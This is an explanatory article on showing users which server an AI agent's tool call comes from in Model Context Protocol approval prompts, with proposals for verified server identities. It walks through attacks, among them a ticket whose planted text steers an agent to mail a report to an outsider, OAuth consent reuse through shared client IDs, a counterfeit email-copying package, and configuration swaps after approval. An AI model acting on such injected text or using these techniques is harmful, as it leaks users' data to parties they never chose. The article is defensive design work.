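# Showing users which server an AI agent's tool call comes from: attribution in approval prompts

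## How a tool call reaches an approval prompt

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools. Tools let it search a mailbox, change a file, run code or pay an invoice. The people who build an agent rarely write all of its tools. Many come from other companies, and some from volunteers who publish them online. Before the agent does something with consequences, the application that runs it often pauses and shows an approval prompt, a dialog that asks the user to allow or refuse the action. Attribution means stating which party an action comes from, so that the user can judge that party as well as the action.

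The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs that offer tools and data. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits when it announced the version of 28 July 2026. Automated builds presumably account for a good part of that figure, but the standard is clearly widely used. It matters for approval prompts because it determines which facts are sent with a request and which ones only the application has.

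### Who takes part

The host application is the program the user sees, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code or Anthropic's chat application, Claude Desktop. It runs the agent, displays the approval prompts and connects to outside programs called servers, which can run on the user's own machine or on the internet. Inside the host application, a component called a client manages each connection, so an application with five servers has five clients.

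Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) leaves decisions about consent to the host application, which enforces security policy and handles the user's answers. Each server receives only the context it needs for its own work. The full conversation stays with the host application, and no server can see into another. Only the host application knows every server involved and where a given call will go, so it has to supply any server name that appears in an approval prompt.

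Suppose an employee asks an agent to send the quarterly report to the company's auditors. The host application is connected to three servers. The first is a mail server, run by the employer, which sends email from the employee's work account. The second is a notes server, written by a member of the open-source community, which the employee installed to keep meeting notes. The third connects to an issue tracker, where colleagues and customers report problems. The mail server and the notes server both offer a tool named send_message. The mail server's tool sends an email, while the notes server's tool sends text to other people through the notes service.

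### One call, step by step

The application first requests each server's list of tools by sending a tools/list message. The server replies with an entry for each tool, containing a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool takes. An entry may also contain a display title, icons and annotations (short statements about how the tool behaves). The server supplies all of this, so Model Context Protocol's *Tools* requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

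Next, the application merges the lists. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the project's walkthrough for developers, calls the result a "unified tool registry" that the language model can use. The sample code there fetches each client's list in turn and appends its entries to a single list. A tool entry has no field for the server that supplied it, so the merged list doesn't record that one send_message belongs to the employer and the other to the notes server. The sample is only pseudo-code, and a product may well do more, since tool names need to be unique only within one server and two servers can easily use the same one (a tool-name collision).

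The model now reads the employee's request, the conversation so far and the merged list, and outputs the name of a tool and its arguments. In the example, the tool would be send_message, and the arguments would be the auditors' address and the text of the report. This output is a proposal that takes effect only if the application acts on it.

At this point the application decides whether to ask the user for approval. The protocol has no fixed place for that decision. The specification's diagram of a tool call includes the model, the client and the server but no user, and it goes straight from the choice of a tool to its invocation. Similarly, the walkthrough's sample function for handling a call only finds the right client, calls the tool and adds the result to the conversation. A product's developers add the approval prompt between the model's choice and the call.

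Applications can ask for approval in different ways. In a guide for developers, the Model Context Protocol project says that applications "can" implement approval dialogs for individual calls, settings that approve certain safe operations in advance, and logs of everything the tools have done. One product might ask before every call. Another might ask the first time and offer a standing approval, such as "always allow", that lets later calls run without a prompt. Asking every time may not be safer, because people who see many similar prompts tend to approve them without reading them (approval fatigue).

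If the application asks for approval, the employee sees a dialog describing the proposed call and allows or refuses it. If the employee refuses, the application sends nothing to the server. If the employee approves, the application has to find the client that should handle the call, and the walkthrough's sample code looks it up by tool name only. That works when the registry contains one send_message tool, but if it contains two, the sample doesn't specify which client the lookup returns, and the employee has in effect approved whichever one it returns.

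The application then sends a tools/call message through the chosen client. The message contains the tool's name and arguments, the protocol version, the list of features the application supports and, normally, the application's own name and version. It doesn't need to name the server, because each client talks to exactly one. The model's proposal doesn't identify the executing server, the one that will carry out the call, either. A developer who wants to show it in the prompt has to get it from the host application, which holds the routing information.

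The server returns its result through the same client, and the application adds it to the conversation. The model reads the result along with everything else there and may propose another call. The protocol keeps the servers separate, but the host application gives their descriptions and results to the same model. Although the issue tracker cannot read the employee's mail, a sentence in one of its tickets can therefore reach the model that decides when to use the mail server.

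### The confused deputy

Security researchers call the weakness that this arrangement creates the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a system directory called SYSX. Any customer could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write files in that directory.

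The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A customer learned its name and gave that name to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own permission for SYSX. The compiler had no way to specify which of them it was using for a given file. He did not blame the code that wrote the output, which was correct when written and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. Having the compiler check for forbidden file names would not have helped either, he thought, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. The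 compiler was a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use that authority for a party who lacks it.

Tymshare first fixed the problem with a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The customer would then have had to supply such a reference with the job, and a customer with no right to the billing file could not have supplied one for it.

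Like Hardy's compiler, an agent holds authority from several sources at once, here the employee's access to mail, notes and tickets, and text from one source can lead it to use its authority from another. The problem goes further than in Hardy's case. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that a language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy because it enforces no boundary between instructions and data.

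In Hardy's story, the operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write the file, but it did not establish on whose behalf the compiler was writing. An approval prompt adds a person at the corresponding point in an agent's work, and that person can notice a mismatch that a permission check would miss. However, the employee can notice that the report is about to go through the wrong server only if the prompt identifies the server.

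### What the specification requires

The specification follows a long-standing internet convention of using capitalized key words to show how binding each requirement is. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason, after weighing the consequences.

The Model Context Protocol uses SHOULD for nearly every tool-call requirement that concerns the user. There SHOULD always be a person who can deny a call. Applications SHOULD make clear which tools they expose to the model, visibly indicate when a tool runs, and present confirmation prompts. They SHOULD also show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, to avoid malicious or accidental data leaks.

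The recommendations differ somewhat on when to ask the user for confirmation. The tools page recommends it "for operations" in one place and "on sensitive operations" in another, without defining "sensitive". In a draft overview of the specification from before the July release, the Model Context Protocol project set a seemingly stricter rule that host applications must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. But that "must" is in lowercase, and under the overview's own convention the key words have their defined force only in capitals. The project also acknowledged that the protocol itself cannot enforce such principles.

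The rules are firmer for elicitation, the feature that lets a server ask the user for information through the host application, typically in the middle of a call. The server replies to a tools/call message that it needs more input, and the application asks the user and then resends the call with the answer attached. A server can use elicitation to collect a missing detail or get confirmation. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said in Model Context Protocol's July announcement that the new version would let Supabase's tools confirm a new project's cost, or a query that would delete data, before going ahead.

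Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* requires clients to provide an interface that makes clear which server is making a request. It states this requirement twice, in the feature description and under security. The requirement formally applies to the client, but the host application draws the dialog that the user sees.

| | Approval of a tool call | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the server | No stated duty | MUST make clear which server is asking |
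| Showing the content | SHOULD show the tool's inputs | MUST let the user review and change answers to a form; MUST show the full address of any web page before the user agrees to open it |
| Refusing | SHOULD give a person the ability to deny the call | MUST offer clear ways to decline and to cancel |

The tools page does not require an application to name the server in an approval prompt. The nearest provision is about name collisions. An application that combines tools from several servers SHOULD have a way to tell them apart, such as a prefix that identifies the server. That would help, but the provision applies to how the application labels tools and does not cover what the user sees when approving one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists how the July release differs from the November 2025 version, includes a change to how elicitation requests are sent but no new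 requirement for approvals.

The specification does not explain the difference. Its designers may have considered elicitation riskier because the server addresses the user directly and could pose as someone else. That worry is fair, but the distinction is hard to justify because both elicitation and tool calls send information to a server. An elicitation form sends what the user types, and a tool call sends its arguments, which in the example include the whole quarterly report. The stated purpose of showing a tool's inputs is to prevent leaks, and whether the report has leaked depends on who receives it. To judge that, the employee needs the prompt to show the recipient server as well as the text.

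Each product's developers therefore decide whether to ask for approval at all, which calls count as sensitive, and whether the prompt names the executing server. If it does, they must also decide where the name comes from, because Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns against relying on a server's self-reported name for security decisions. Two applications can make these choices differently and both conform to the specification. For the same call to the same server, the employee may see the server's name in one application and only the tool's name in the other.

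A product can follow every recommendation about confirmation and still show the employee only a dialog that asks whether to allow send_message, with the auditors' address, the text of the report, and buttons to allow or refuse. If the two tools take the same arguments, the dialog is identical whether the report would go through the employer's mail server or the notes server. If the notes server then replies that it needs its own confirmation, the application must make clear which server sent that request, but by then the notes server already has the report.

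## How a wrong or missing server name leads to wrong approvals

A user who sees an approval prompt may want to know where the request came from, which can mean at least four things: which server will execute the call, which server's content led the model to propose it, whose account the server will use, or who wrote the words in the prompt. The answers can all differ for a single call. A line such as "From: mail server" could answer any of these questions, and a user who mistakes which one it answers may be worse off than with no line at all.

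### Four meanings of "where did this come from?"

In the quarterly report example, the server that executes the call matters most. The employee sees a dialog that names the send_message tool but no server. Because the task was to send an email, the employee assumes the call will go to the employer's mail server and allows it. If the application then routes the call to the notes server, that server receives the whole report. Nothing in the dialog was false, but it omitted the server, and seeing "notes server" would have been enough for the employee to refuse.

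Sometimes the prompt names the executing server correctly and it doesn't help. Suppose the agent has read a ticket in the issue tracker which mentions that the auditors have a new email address. The model proposes sending the report to that address through the employer's mail server, and the prompt names the mail server. The employee infers that the agent took the address from the company's contacts. In fact an outsider wrote the ticket, and the mail server, working exactly as it should, sends the report to that outsider. What the employee needed to know was the influencing server, the one whose content led the model to propose the call. (A tool's description can steer the model in the same way.)

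A server also acts through somebody's account. Suppose the IT department runs one mail server for the whole finance team, and the server keeps using the sign-in of the first person who used it, the finance director. Another employee sees the right server, address and text in the prompt and approves the email, assuming it will go out under their own name, but it goes out under the director's. If the prompt had shown the sending account, the employee would have stopped.

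Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed 6,137 MCP servers and found that 2,846 (46.4%) either did not check authorization or kept an earlier authorization and applied it to later calls, whoever made them. The system behind the server, such as the mail system, receives only the server's identity, so it cannot identify the agent or person calling. The host application may lack this information too, because the server holds the credentials. A tool can also be linked to the wrong account from the start. In slides for the security conference Black Hat (2025), Kaixuan Luo and colleagues recalled finding attacks that exploit such links on 24 major platforms, including voice assistants and services that automate office work.

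Errors about the account are hard to trace. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, described an agent that borrows a shared administrator account to grant an employee access to data. The log records the service account but not the employee's request, so nobody can later establish who requested or approved the change.

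Users can easily overlook who wrote the words in an approval prompt, because the host application draws the whole dialog in its own style. Suppose the notes server has given its tool the title "Send work email". The employee sees that title in the same typeface as the buttons, takes it for the application's own description and allows the call, and the report goes to the notes server. A mark showing that the notes server wrote the title would have given the employee a reason to doubt it. For elicitation, Model Context Protocol's rule on naming the server largely solves this problem, because the server that sends the request normally writes the question too. But in an approval prompt, the application writes the buttons, the server writes the tool's title and the model writes the arguments.

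An application can answer some of these questions more reliably than others. It can identify the executing server from its own routing records, and it can identify the words it wrote itself. Information about the account may exist only on the server. The application will often have to infer which content led the model to propose a call.

### How an approval reaches the wrong party

The employee has the right to send the report, so clicking Allow grants real authority, but it grants that authority to the wrong server. This happens without anyone stealing a password or forging a click.

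The error begins when the application uses the model's proposed call for two separate lookups. One finds the text or icon to display, such as a tool name, a server name or a logo, and the other finds the connection that will carry the call. Unless the developer has tied the lookups together, they can return different servers. The employee sees only what is displayed and decides on that basis, for example, that the mail server may send this report to the auditors. The application keeps only the "yes" and sends the call through the connection found by the second lookup. Because the call is valid, the server that receives it has no basis for refusing it.

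Like Hardy's compiler, the application now uses its authority, here the employee's consent, for a party the employee did not choose. Later checks are unlikely to catch the error because they can only confirm that the user approved the call, which is true. Vuppala advises that the record of an approval should state what the user saw, and that the approval should cover only that. In the example, the record would then include the mail server, and the application would have grounds to stop a call to the notes server.

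If the prompt names no server, the employee assumes the call comes from the one that would make sense, and the application has no record of that guess. A wrong guess may be harder to discover afterwards than a wrong name in the prompt, because an investigator can find a wrong name by comparing the dialog with the log, but can't do this when the dialog gives no name.

Two other failures can do the same damage but need different fixes. In the first, the prompt correctly names the notes server and the employee approves anyway, perhaps because they think the service is safe or because they didn't read the name. Better evidence about the server or fewer prompts might prevent this. In the second, the application makes the call without showing a prompt, because its developer classed the call as harmless or because the employee once chose "always allow". Fixing this requires changing the rules about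 when to show a prompt.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, puts confused deputies and consent fatigue in the same broad category because it groups threats by the kind of countermeasure they need. That may suit a security team planning its controls, but the distinction matters a good deal to someone designing a prompt, because a more accurate server name doesn't help a user who has stopped reading names.

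### Consent for one client, used by another

The official guidance on MCP security describes a confused deputy that arises when a user signs in through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account at another service without sharing the password. The name at issue here is that of the program asking for access, called the client. The client sends the user's browser to the service's authorization server, which displays a consent page. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser to the client's redirect address with a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for an access token to the account. The authorization server recognises each client by a client ID.

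Many companies have built their MCP server as a proxy in front of a service they already run. Many different client programs connect to the proxy, but it connects to the service under a single fixed client ID. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* traces this to a lack of support for dynamic client registration, which lets MCP clients register automatically with servers where they aren't yet registered. Only 27 of the 660 authorization servers Obsidian tested supported it, so the MCP servers registered the clients themselves and used the shared ID for all of them.

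Model Context Protocol lists four conditions that must all hold for the attack to work:

- The proxy uses a fixed client ID with the third party's authorization server.
- The proxy lets clients register themselves.
- The authorization server sets a cookie in the user's browser after the first consent.
- The proxy does not obtain its own consent for each client before passing the user on.

A user first connects a legitimate client and agrees on the consent page, and the authorization server records consent for the shared ID in a cookie. Later, an attacker registers another client with the proxy, using a redirect address the attacker controls, and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The proxy then sends its own code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the service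 as that user.

The user saw one proper consent page and later opened a link that didn't ask for consent. The authorization server skipped the page the second time because it already had a consent on file, recorded under an ID that several programs shared. The missing prompt therefore resulted from wrong attribution in the server's record, rather than from an application that never asks.

To prevent this attack, the Model Context Protocol requires a separate consent for each client. The proxy MUST keep a list of the client IDs that each user has approved and check it before sending the user on to the third party. Its consent page MUST show the requesting client's name, the specific permissions requested and the redirect address to which the tokens will go. The page MUST also protect against forged requests and against other sites that embed it in a frame to capture clicks. If the proxy remembers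 consent in a cookie, it MUST bind the cookie to the particular client, because a cookie that records only that the user has consented would allow the same attack. These requirements are much stricter than anything in the specification about approving a tool call. The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecated dynamic client registration, but the attack still applies to proxies that support it.

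Obsidian found such flaws in servers run by several well-known organisations and reported them in July and August 2025. The vendors had fixed them by late September, and the guidance followed in November. Some servers had a consent page, but it left out the client's name or the redirect address, so users could not check that detail before approving.

The payment company Square had added a consent page to its MCP server, but the server did not check that the person who gave consent was the person who then signed in. An attacker could approve their own client and have the victim's browser complete the sign-in, which gave the attacker access to the victim's transaction history and bank account details. Square's first fix restricted the redirect addresses of new clients, but clients registered earlier still worked.

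FastMCP, a widely used framework for building MCP servers, had the same gap. According to NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), a record kept by the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, the framework did not check that the browser finishing the sign-in was the one in which someone had just consented. Version 3.2.0 corrected this. According to the record, many providers legitimately skip the consent page for programs the user has already authorized, so skipping it is not a fault in itself. That seems right, but it means a consent record must correctly identify both who gave consent and who received it.

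*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common bad consent pages are. The team tested 119 servers that used OAuth and inspected the pages by hand. On 72 of the servers (60.5%), the page did not show the redirect address. In another test, 12 of the 119 (10.1%) accepted client IDs without checking that anyone had registered them, so an attacker's request could appear on the consent page under the name of a familiar application. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, the team could test only these 119 from outside, and all 119 supported dynamic client registration, so the proportions could well be different among the rest.

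The missing redirect address is the more serious omission because the address determines who gets the code, while the client's name is only a label. The Model Context Protocol requires authorization servers to display the address's hostname. A desktop application normally receives its code at "localhost", meaning the user's own computer, but a malicious program on the same computer could receive it instead, and the user would see the same hostname. The specification therefore recommends an additional warning when a client has only localhost addresses.

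### A macOS prompt with the wrong name

macOS asks for the user's permission before an application can use the camera, the microphone or certain private files. Noah Gregory's *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?*, published on wts.dev, describes a flaw in these prompts, CVE-2025-31250. One application could make macOS display a prompt naming a second application and apply the user's answer to a third. The first application could also get the permission itself while the prompt named another application.

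In one of Gregory's scenarios, a malicious macOS application waits until the user opens Voice Memos, Apple's sound recorder, and then triggers the prompt. It can time this because applications on macOS can often see which program is in front. The user sees a genuine system dialog in which Voice Memos requests the microphone, finds this reasonable and clicks Allow. macOS then gives the malicious application access to the microphone. If the dialog had named the malicious application, the user would have had an obvious reason to refuse.

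The flaw arose because macOS looked up the application twice, using separate fields in the request to the background process that manages permissions. It used a file path to find the name for the dialog and an identifier to decide which application to enter in its permissions database. Both fields should have referred to the same application, but macOS didn't check that they did. The function containing the flaw was meant for requests by one application to control another, but a request could leave the other application blank and ask for the camera or microphone instead.

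Gregory suggested that Apple check that both fields referred to the same application. Apple's fix went further, and as far as Gregory could tell from testing it, macOS now silently drops such requests. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Sequoia 15.5* (2025) lists the fix under 12 May 2025 and credits Gregory. Apple left the fix out of the updates it released that day for the older Ventura and Sonoma versions, and later confirmed to Gregory that it would not add it to them.

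Apple calls the flaw an "information disclosure issue", and INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates it as medium, at 5.5, in *CVE-2025-31250* (2025). The rating is defensible because the user still had to click Allow and the flaw worked only for some permissions. But the description covers only the eventual harm, an application reading private data, and omits the misleading dialog that made it possible. A developer searching such databases for prompts that named the wrong party would miss this flaw. Users could also have trouble finding the error, because Gregory found that if they had allowed one application to control another, the permission did not appear in System Settings, where people would normally go to revoke it.

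Comparing the two fields would not stop a related trick described in Mysk's *Silent Replacement of Trusted macOS App Executables* (2026). A malicious program already running on a Mac can replace the main program file of an application downloaded from the web, such as the messenger Signal. When the replacement requests private files or stored secrets, macOS displays Signal's name and icon because the new file is inside Signal's folder. The permission also refers to Signal, even though Signal's developers did not write the code making the request.

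Apple decided this needed no fix. It pointed out, fairly, that the attacker must already be able to run code as the user and that the replacement does not inherit Signal's earlier permissions. It also classed persuading a user to approve the prompts as social engineering. That argument is weaker, because the user is persuaded largely by what Apple's own dialog shows, and would find nothing wrong with it even after studying it closely. Mysk proposed that the prompt show the identity the developer used to sign the code, along with the application's name and icon.

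### When the effect looks the same

A designer might object that users care about what will happen, not which server does it. Someone approving an email wants to see the recipient and the text, and the server's name is a technical detail that makes the dialog longer. This is right for some actions. If two servers would delete the same calendar entry through the same account, and neither would learn anything from the call, the user loses little by not knowing which one will do it.

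An approval dialog can describe only what the application will ask the server to do, and the server may do more. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, keeps the code for its MCP server on GitHub. Somebody copied the code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of software packages. According to Koi Security, which discovered the fraud, the counterfeit worked flawlessly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reported that the package was downloaded 1,500 times a week. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its server on npm before the incident.

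An approval prompt that displayed only the call's effect would have been identical for the official server and the counterfeit, with the same tool, recipient and text. The email arrived in both cases, so a user who checked the result would have found nothing wrong. Only knowing who had made the server could have changed the user's decision.

The choice of server matters even when no one is dishonest. In the quarterly report example, the auditors might receive the same text from either server. But the employer's mail server keeps the report within systems the employer has chosen, while the notes server passes it to an outside service that may store it for years. An employee may be allowed to send the report through the mail server but not through the notes server.

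Showing the server's name, "postmark-mcp", in the approval prompt would not have helped users spot the counterfeit, because the genuine server had the same name. Naming the publisher would have helped users who thought they had installed Postmark's own product. It would have been less help to users who knew the package came from an independent developer and trusted it after 15 good versions, because they could have seen the correct publisher and still wrongly approved the call.

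A prompt before the tool call comes too late to stop some counterfeit servers. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-supabase (npm)*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a package with a name close to that of Supabase's official MCP server. Installing or starting the package sent details of the user's computer to an outside address before an agent could propose any call. The user could have refused it only when adding the server. The Model Context Protocol requires applications that set up local servers with one click to show the exact command, without truncation, before running it. That command would have contained the package's name, but to catch the fraud the user would have had to know that the official name begins with a publisher's prefix, which the counterfeit lacked.

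## Giving each server an identity the application can vouch for

An application needs a server identity to tell the genuine Postmark server from the counterfeit of the same name. A server identity is a record by which the application recognises a server, based on facts the server cannot simply declare. The application needs a verified identity to be sure that today's server is the one the user agreed to last month, but that identity doesn't make the server safe.

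### What a server reports about itself

A server gives its name and version in a field called serverInfo. The July 2026 release of Model Context Protocol removed the opening handshake between client and server, and the protocol now recommends that servers include this field in every result. A server could therefore give one name with its tool list and another with its next result.

The Model Context Protocol specification states that the field's contents are "self-reported by the sender and are not verified by the protocol". It says they are intended for display, logging and debugging, and that applications SHOULD NOT rely on them for security decisions. These two pieces of advice conflict in an approval prompt, which displays a name so that the user can make a security decision. The safer reading is that the prompt should omit the self-reported name, or at least mark it as the server's own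 claim.

Server names don't have to be unique either. The Model Context Protocol specification warns developers not to rely on the serverInfo name to distinguish between tools with the same name, such as "search". If an application adds a prefix to tool names to avoid collisions, it has to take the prefix from its own records. A tool's title is optional display text, and the specification doesn't prohibit misleading titles.

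The rules on icons are longer, but they address dangers other than impersonation. Clients must treat icons as untrusted input, because an image file can contain executable code, exhaust the computer's memory or reveal the user's activity to a third party. They should also check that an icon's address has the same web origin as the server, which means the same scheme (such as https), host name and port. This check doesn't prevent impersonation, because the owner of a malicious server can upload a copy of another company's logo to their own site. The server can also put the image data directly into the icon field, which leaves no host name to compare. A designer who wants icons in approval prompts would do better to draw a few generic ones for local and remote servers.

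### Facts the application can check

Some of the better evidence depends on a hash, or digest, a short value calculated from a file or text. If the original changes, recalculating the hash almost certainly gives a different value, so the application can detect the change without keeping a full copy.

| Anchor | What it proves | How it fails | What to display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier assigned by the application | This is the same entry in the application's list | The program or address behind the entry can change | Nothing; it is for the application's own use |
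| Label chosen by the user | The user gave the entry this name | The label may be vague, or may really come from a shared file | The label, as the most familiar name |
| Web origin of a remote server | The connection reaches whoever controls the domain now | The domain may be a look-alike or may have a new owner | The registered domain, in full |
| Exact command and file hash of a local server | The same file will run with the same arguments | The file may download or load other code | The full command at installation, and again if it changes |
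| Code signature | The holder of a publisher's key signed this file | A thief may have the key, or only part of the program may have a signature | The publisher's verified name |
| Registry name tied to a domain | The person who registered the name controlled the domain | The running server may not be the registered one | The domain, and which registry checked it |

No single fact is enough to identify a server. The identifier links everything the application has recorded about the server, the user's label makes it recognisable, and other facts, such as its domain or publisher, connect both to something outside the application. For the notes server, a prompt might show "Meeting notes" with "program on this computer, publisher unknown" beneath it. For the employer's mail server, it might show "Work mail" and the employer's domain.

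Coding tools often read their list of servers from a configuration file inside a project, where each entry has a short name. Anyone who can edit the file can write that name, so the user may not have chosen it, even though it looks like a label they chose. An application should either ask the user for a label when it adds the server or show where the name came from.

For a remote server, the application should store the full address even if it displays only the domain, because two unrelated servers can share a host at different paths. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sensible rule for finding duplicates among servers from plug-ins and online connectors. It ignores the letter case of the scheme and host, a default port and a trailing slash, but treats addresses with a different path, query string or non-default port as separate servers.

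The security company Mitiga demonstrated an attack in which a malicious software package edited Claude Code's configuration. The edit pointed the entry for an Atlassian server to the attackers' proxy, which let them intercept every request to that server. The entry's name could stay the same, so only a comparison with a stored copy of the address the user had originally approved would have revealed the change.

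For a local server, the hard part is deciding which file to hash. Many servers are scripts, started by a command that first names an interpreter, such as node. A hash or signature of the interpreter proves only that the user has a genuine copy of node, so the application has to hash the script and, ideally, the packages it loads. Signatures are more useful for self-contained programs. In Mysk's attack on Signal, for example, the replacement file did not have the developer's signature.

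### Look-alike names and long domains

Two different names can look the same to a user. The Latin letter "a" looks like the Cyrillic "а", and "rn" can pass for "m" in a small typeface. When the user adds a server, the application can compare its name and domain with those already in the list and point out a near match. If the domain mixes alphabets, the application can also show its encoded form, which begins with "xn--".

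Software can also make the opposite mistake and treat different names as the same. Belt reports in *MCP Config Swap* that Claude Code replaced every character other than a letter or digit with an underscore before checking whether the user had approved a server. By that rule, an approval for "notes-server" would also cover "notes_server". Normalising names this way is fine for a warning about similar names, but a permission check should require an exact match of the application's own identifier.

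An application can also reserve names. Anthropic reserves those of Claude Code's built-in servers, such as "computer-use", and Claude Code skips any other server configured under one of them. Under a related change reported in Claude Code's November change log (Anthropic, 2026), if an organisation has declared a plug-in marketplace by name, users can't add one with that name from another source.

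Long domains mislead people because the part that shows who owns a domain is at the end. The owner of notes-host.example can create the address mail.employer.example.notes-host.example without asking the employer. If a narrow dialog cuts off the end, the user sees "mail.employer.example…" and takes it for the employer's mail. The dialog should always show the registered domain and shorten the address from the left. When a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain, the dialog should also show the customer's part. The Public Suffix List, which browsers use, includes many of these companies.

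Long commands cause a similar problem, since a harmless beginning can push the important part out of sight. Claude Code no longer lets users approve a recently blocked call that they can't read in full, even if the terminal window is just too short to show it. That rule would also suit server commands.

### What registries can confirm

A registry lets somebody other than the application check a publisher's claim. The official MCP Registry ties each server's name to an account or a domain. A publisher who signs in with GitHub must use a name that begins with io.github and the account name, as in io.github.alice/weather-server. To use a domain-based name, such as com.example/weather, a publisher must prove control of example.com by adding a DNS record or placing a file on the domain's website. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under the organisation's name, because ordinary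 members could otherwise overwrite its servers.

The registry also checks that a package and its registry entry refer to each other. For a server distributed through npm, Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires the package to contain the registered server name. Whoever copied Postmark's code could have put Postmark's name in the package, but could not have created a registry entry under Postmark's domain without controlling that domain. They could still have registered postmark-mcp under their own GitHub account, so the prompt needs to show the account or domain as well as the last part of the name. It should also avoid suggesting that GitHub publishes every server whose name begins with io.github.

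At the end of November 2026 the registry was still in preview and carried a warning that its data might be reset, so an application should keep its own copy of what it checked. Model Context Protocol describes the registry as a repository for publicly accessible servers. The employer's internal mail server would not be in it, so an application can infer little from a missing entry.

Operating systems can confirm other facts. Microsoft (2025) announced a public preview of its Windows On-Device Registry in November 2025, and its documentation from May 2026 still marked the product as prerelease. The registry lists the MCP servers on a computer and lets users and administrators control which agents may use them. Its command-line tool refers to each server by an ID, which an application could store in its own record.

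Microsoft's MSIX package format gives a server the strongest identity. Microsoft explains that Windows registers a server packaged this way when the user installs the package and removes it from the registry when the user uninstalls the package. In its plans for MCP on Windows, Microsoft also called for signed code, so that Windows could check where a server came from and revoke it if necessary. Servers without a package identity are unavailable through the registry by default, and the user must reduce a protection in Windows Settings to allow them.

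This arrangement excludes many small servers. Microsoft requires a server that runs in the protected environment to be an .exe program with package identity, so the notes server, which is a script, would not qualify as it stands. The registry also doesn't cover every agent on the computer. Origin noted in a review of the system that MCP servers don't have to be registered with Windows. An application that reads its servers from its own configuration file can't rely on the registry and has to build the record itself.

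### Building and checking the record

The application should create the record when the user adds the server. The Model Context Protocol specification's firm rules cover only local servers that a user sets up with one click. It requires the application to show the full command, warn clearly that it will run code on the user's computer, and let the user cancel. It also recommends highlighting dangerous patterns in the command, such as a request for administrator rights. There is no obvious reason to show less when the command comes from a project's configuration file, which somebody else may have written.

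A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Assign a random identifier to the server and ask the user for a label.
2. Show the full local command or remote address, with any publisher or registry name the application has verified, and ask for approval.
3. Store what the user approved, together with a hash of the local program files.
4. Connect to the server, fetch its complete tool list and store a digest of it.
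5. Compare the stored facts with the current ones at every later start, and ask again if they differ.

A local server has to be running before it can send its tool list, and by then a malicious program may already have done damage. The application must therefore check the command and the file hash before it starts the server, then check the tool list before it gives the new descriptions to the model.

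The digest should cover every tool's name, title, description, schemas and annotations, but not details such as how long the application may cache the list. The application should sort the tools before computing the digest, since the specification only recommends that servers return them in a consistent order. The Model Context Protocol allows the list to vary with the permissions of the signed-in account, so a different digest may mean only that the user has signed in with broader permissions. Servers SHOULD announce changes to their tools, but a dishonest one won't, so the application needs to compare the digest each time it fetches the list.

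Suppose the employee approved the notes server in March. It has no signature or registry entry, so the record depends on its command, its script and its tools. In June, somebody edits the server's configuration entry to start a different script.

| Fact | Recorded in March | Found in June | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | srv-7f3a | srv-7f3a | Same |
| Label | Meeting notes | Meeting notes | Same |
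| Command | `node /opt/notes/server.js` | `node /opt/notes/sync.js` | Different |
| Hash of the script | 4be1… | c09d… | Different |
| Digest of the tool list | 81f0… | Not fetched | Not checked |

The comparison of commands fails first, so the application leaves the server stopped, shows the employee the old and new commands, and asks whether to accept the change. If it had compared only the label, the new script would have started without a prompt, and it could have offered the same tools as the old one.

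If somebody had instead replaced the contents of server.js, the commands would have matched but the hash would have differed. A change is harder to catch when the command tells a program called npx to fetch a package from npm and run it, because unless the command includes a version number, npx can fetch a newer release under the same command. The application should record the exact version and hash the downloaded files. Even then, it can't detect a change at the outside service where the notes server stores its text. It also can't detect a change at a remote server, whose operator can alter what a tool does without changing the server's address or the tool's description.

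The record also needs protection, because malicious software that can edit the configuration may be able to edit the stored hashes too. Keeping the record in a separate file helps only a little, and storage protected by the operating system is better.

### Two approvals that outlived a change

Cursor, an AI code editor, used to ask for approval the first time it found an MCP server in a project. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval only to the name of the server's entry. An attacker with write access to a shared project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command under the same name. Cursor then ran the replacement every time the colleague opened the project, without asking again.

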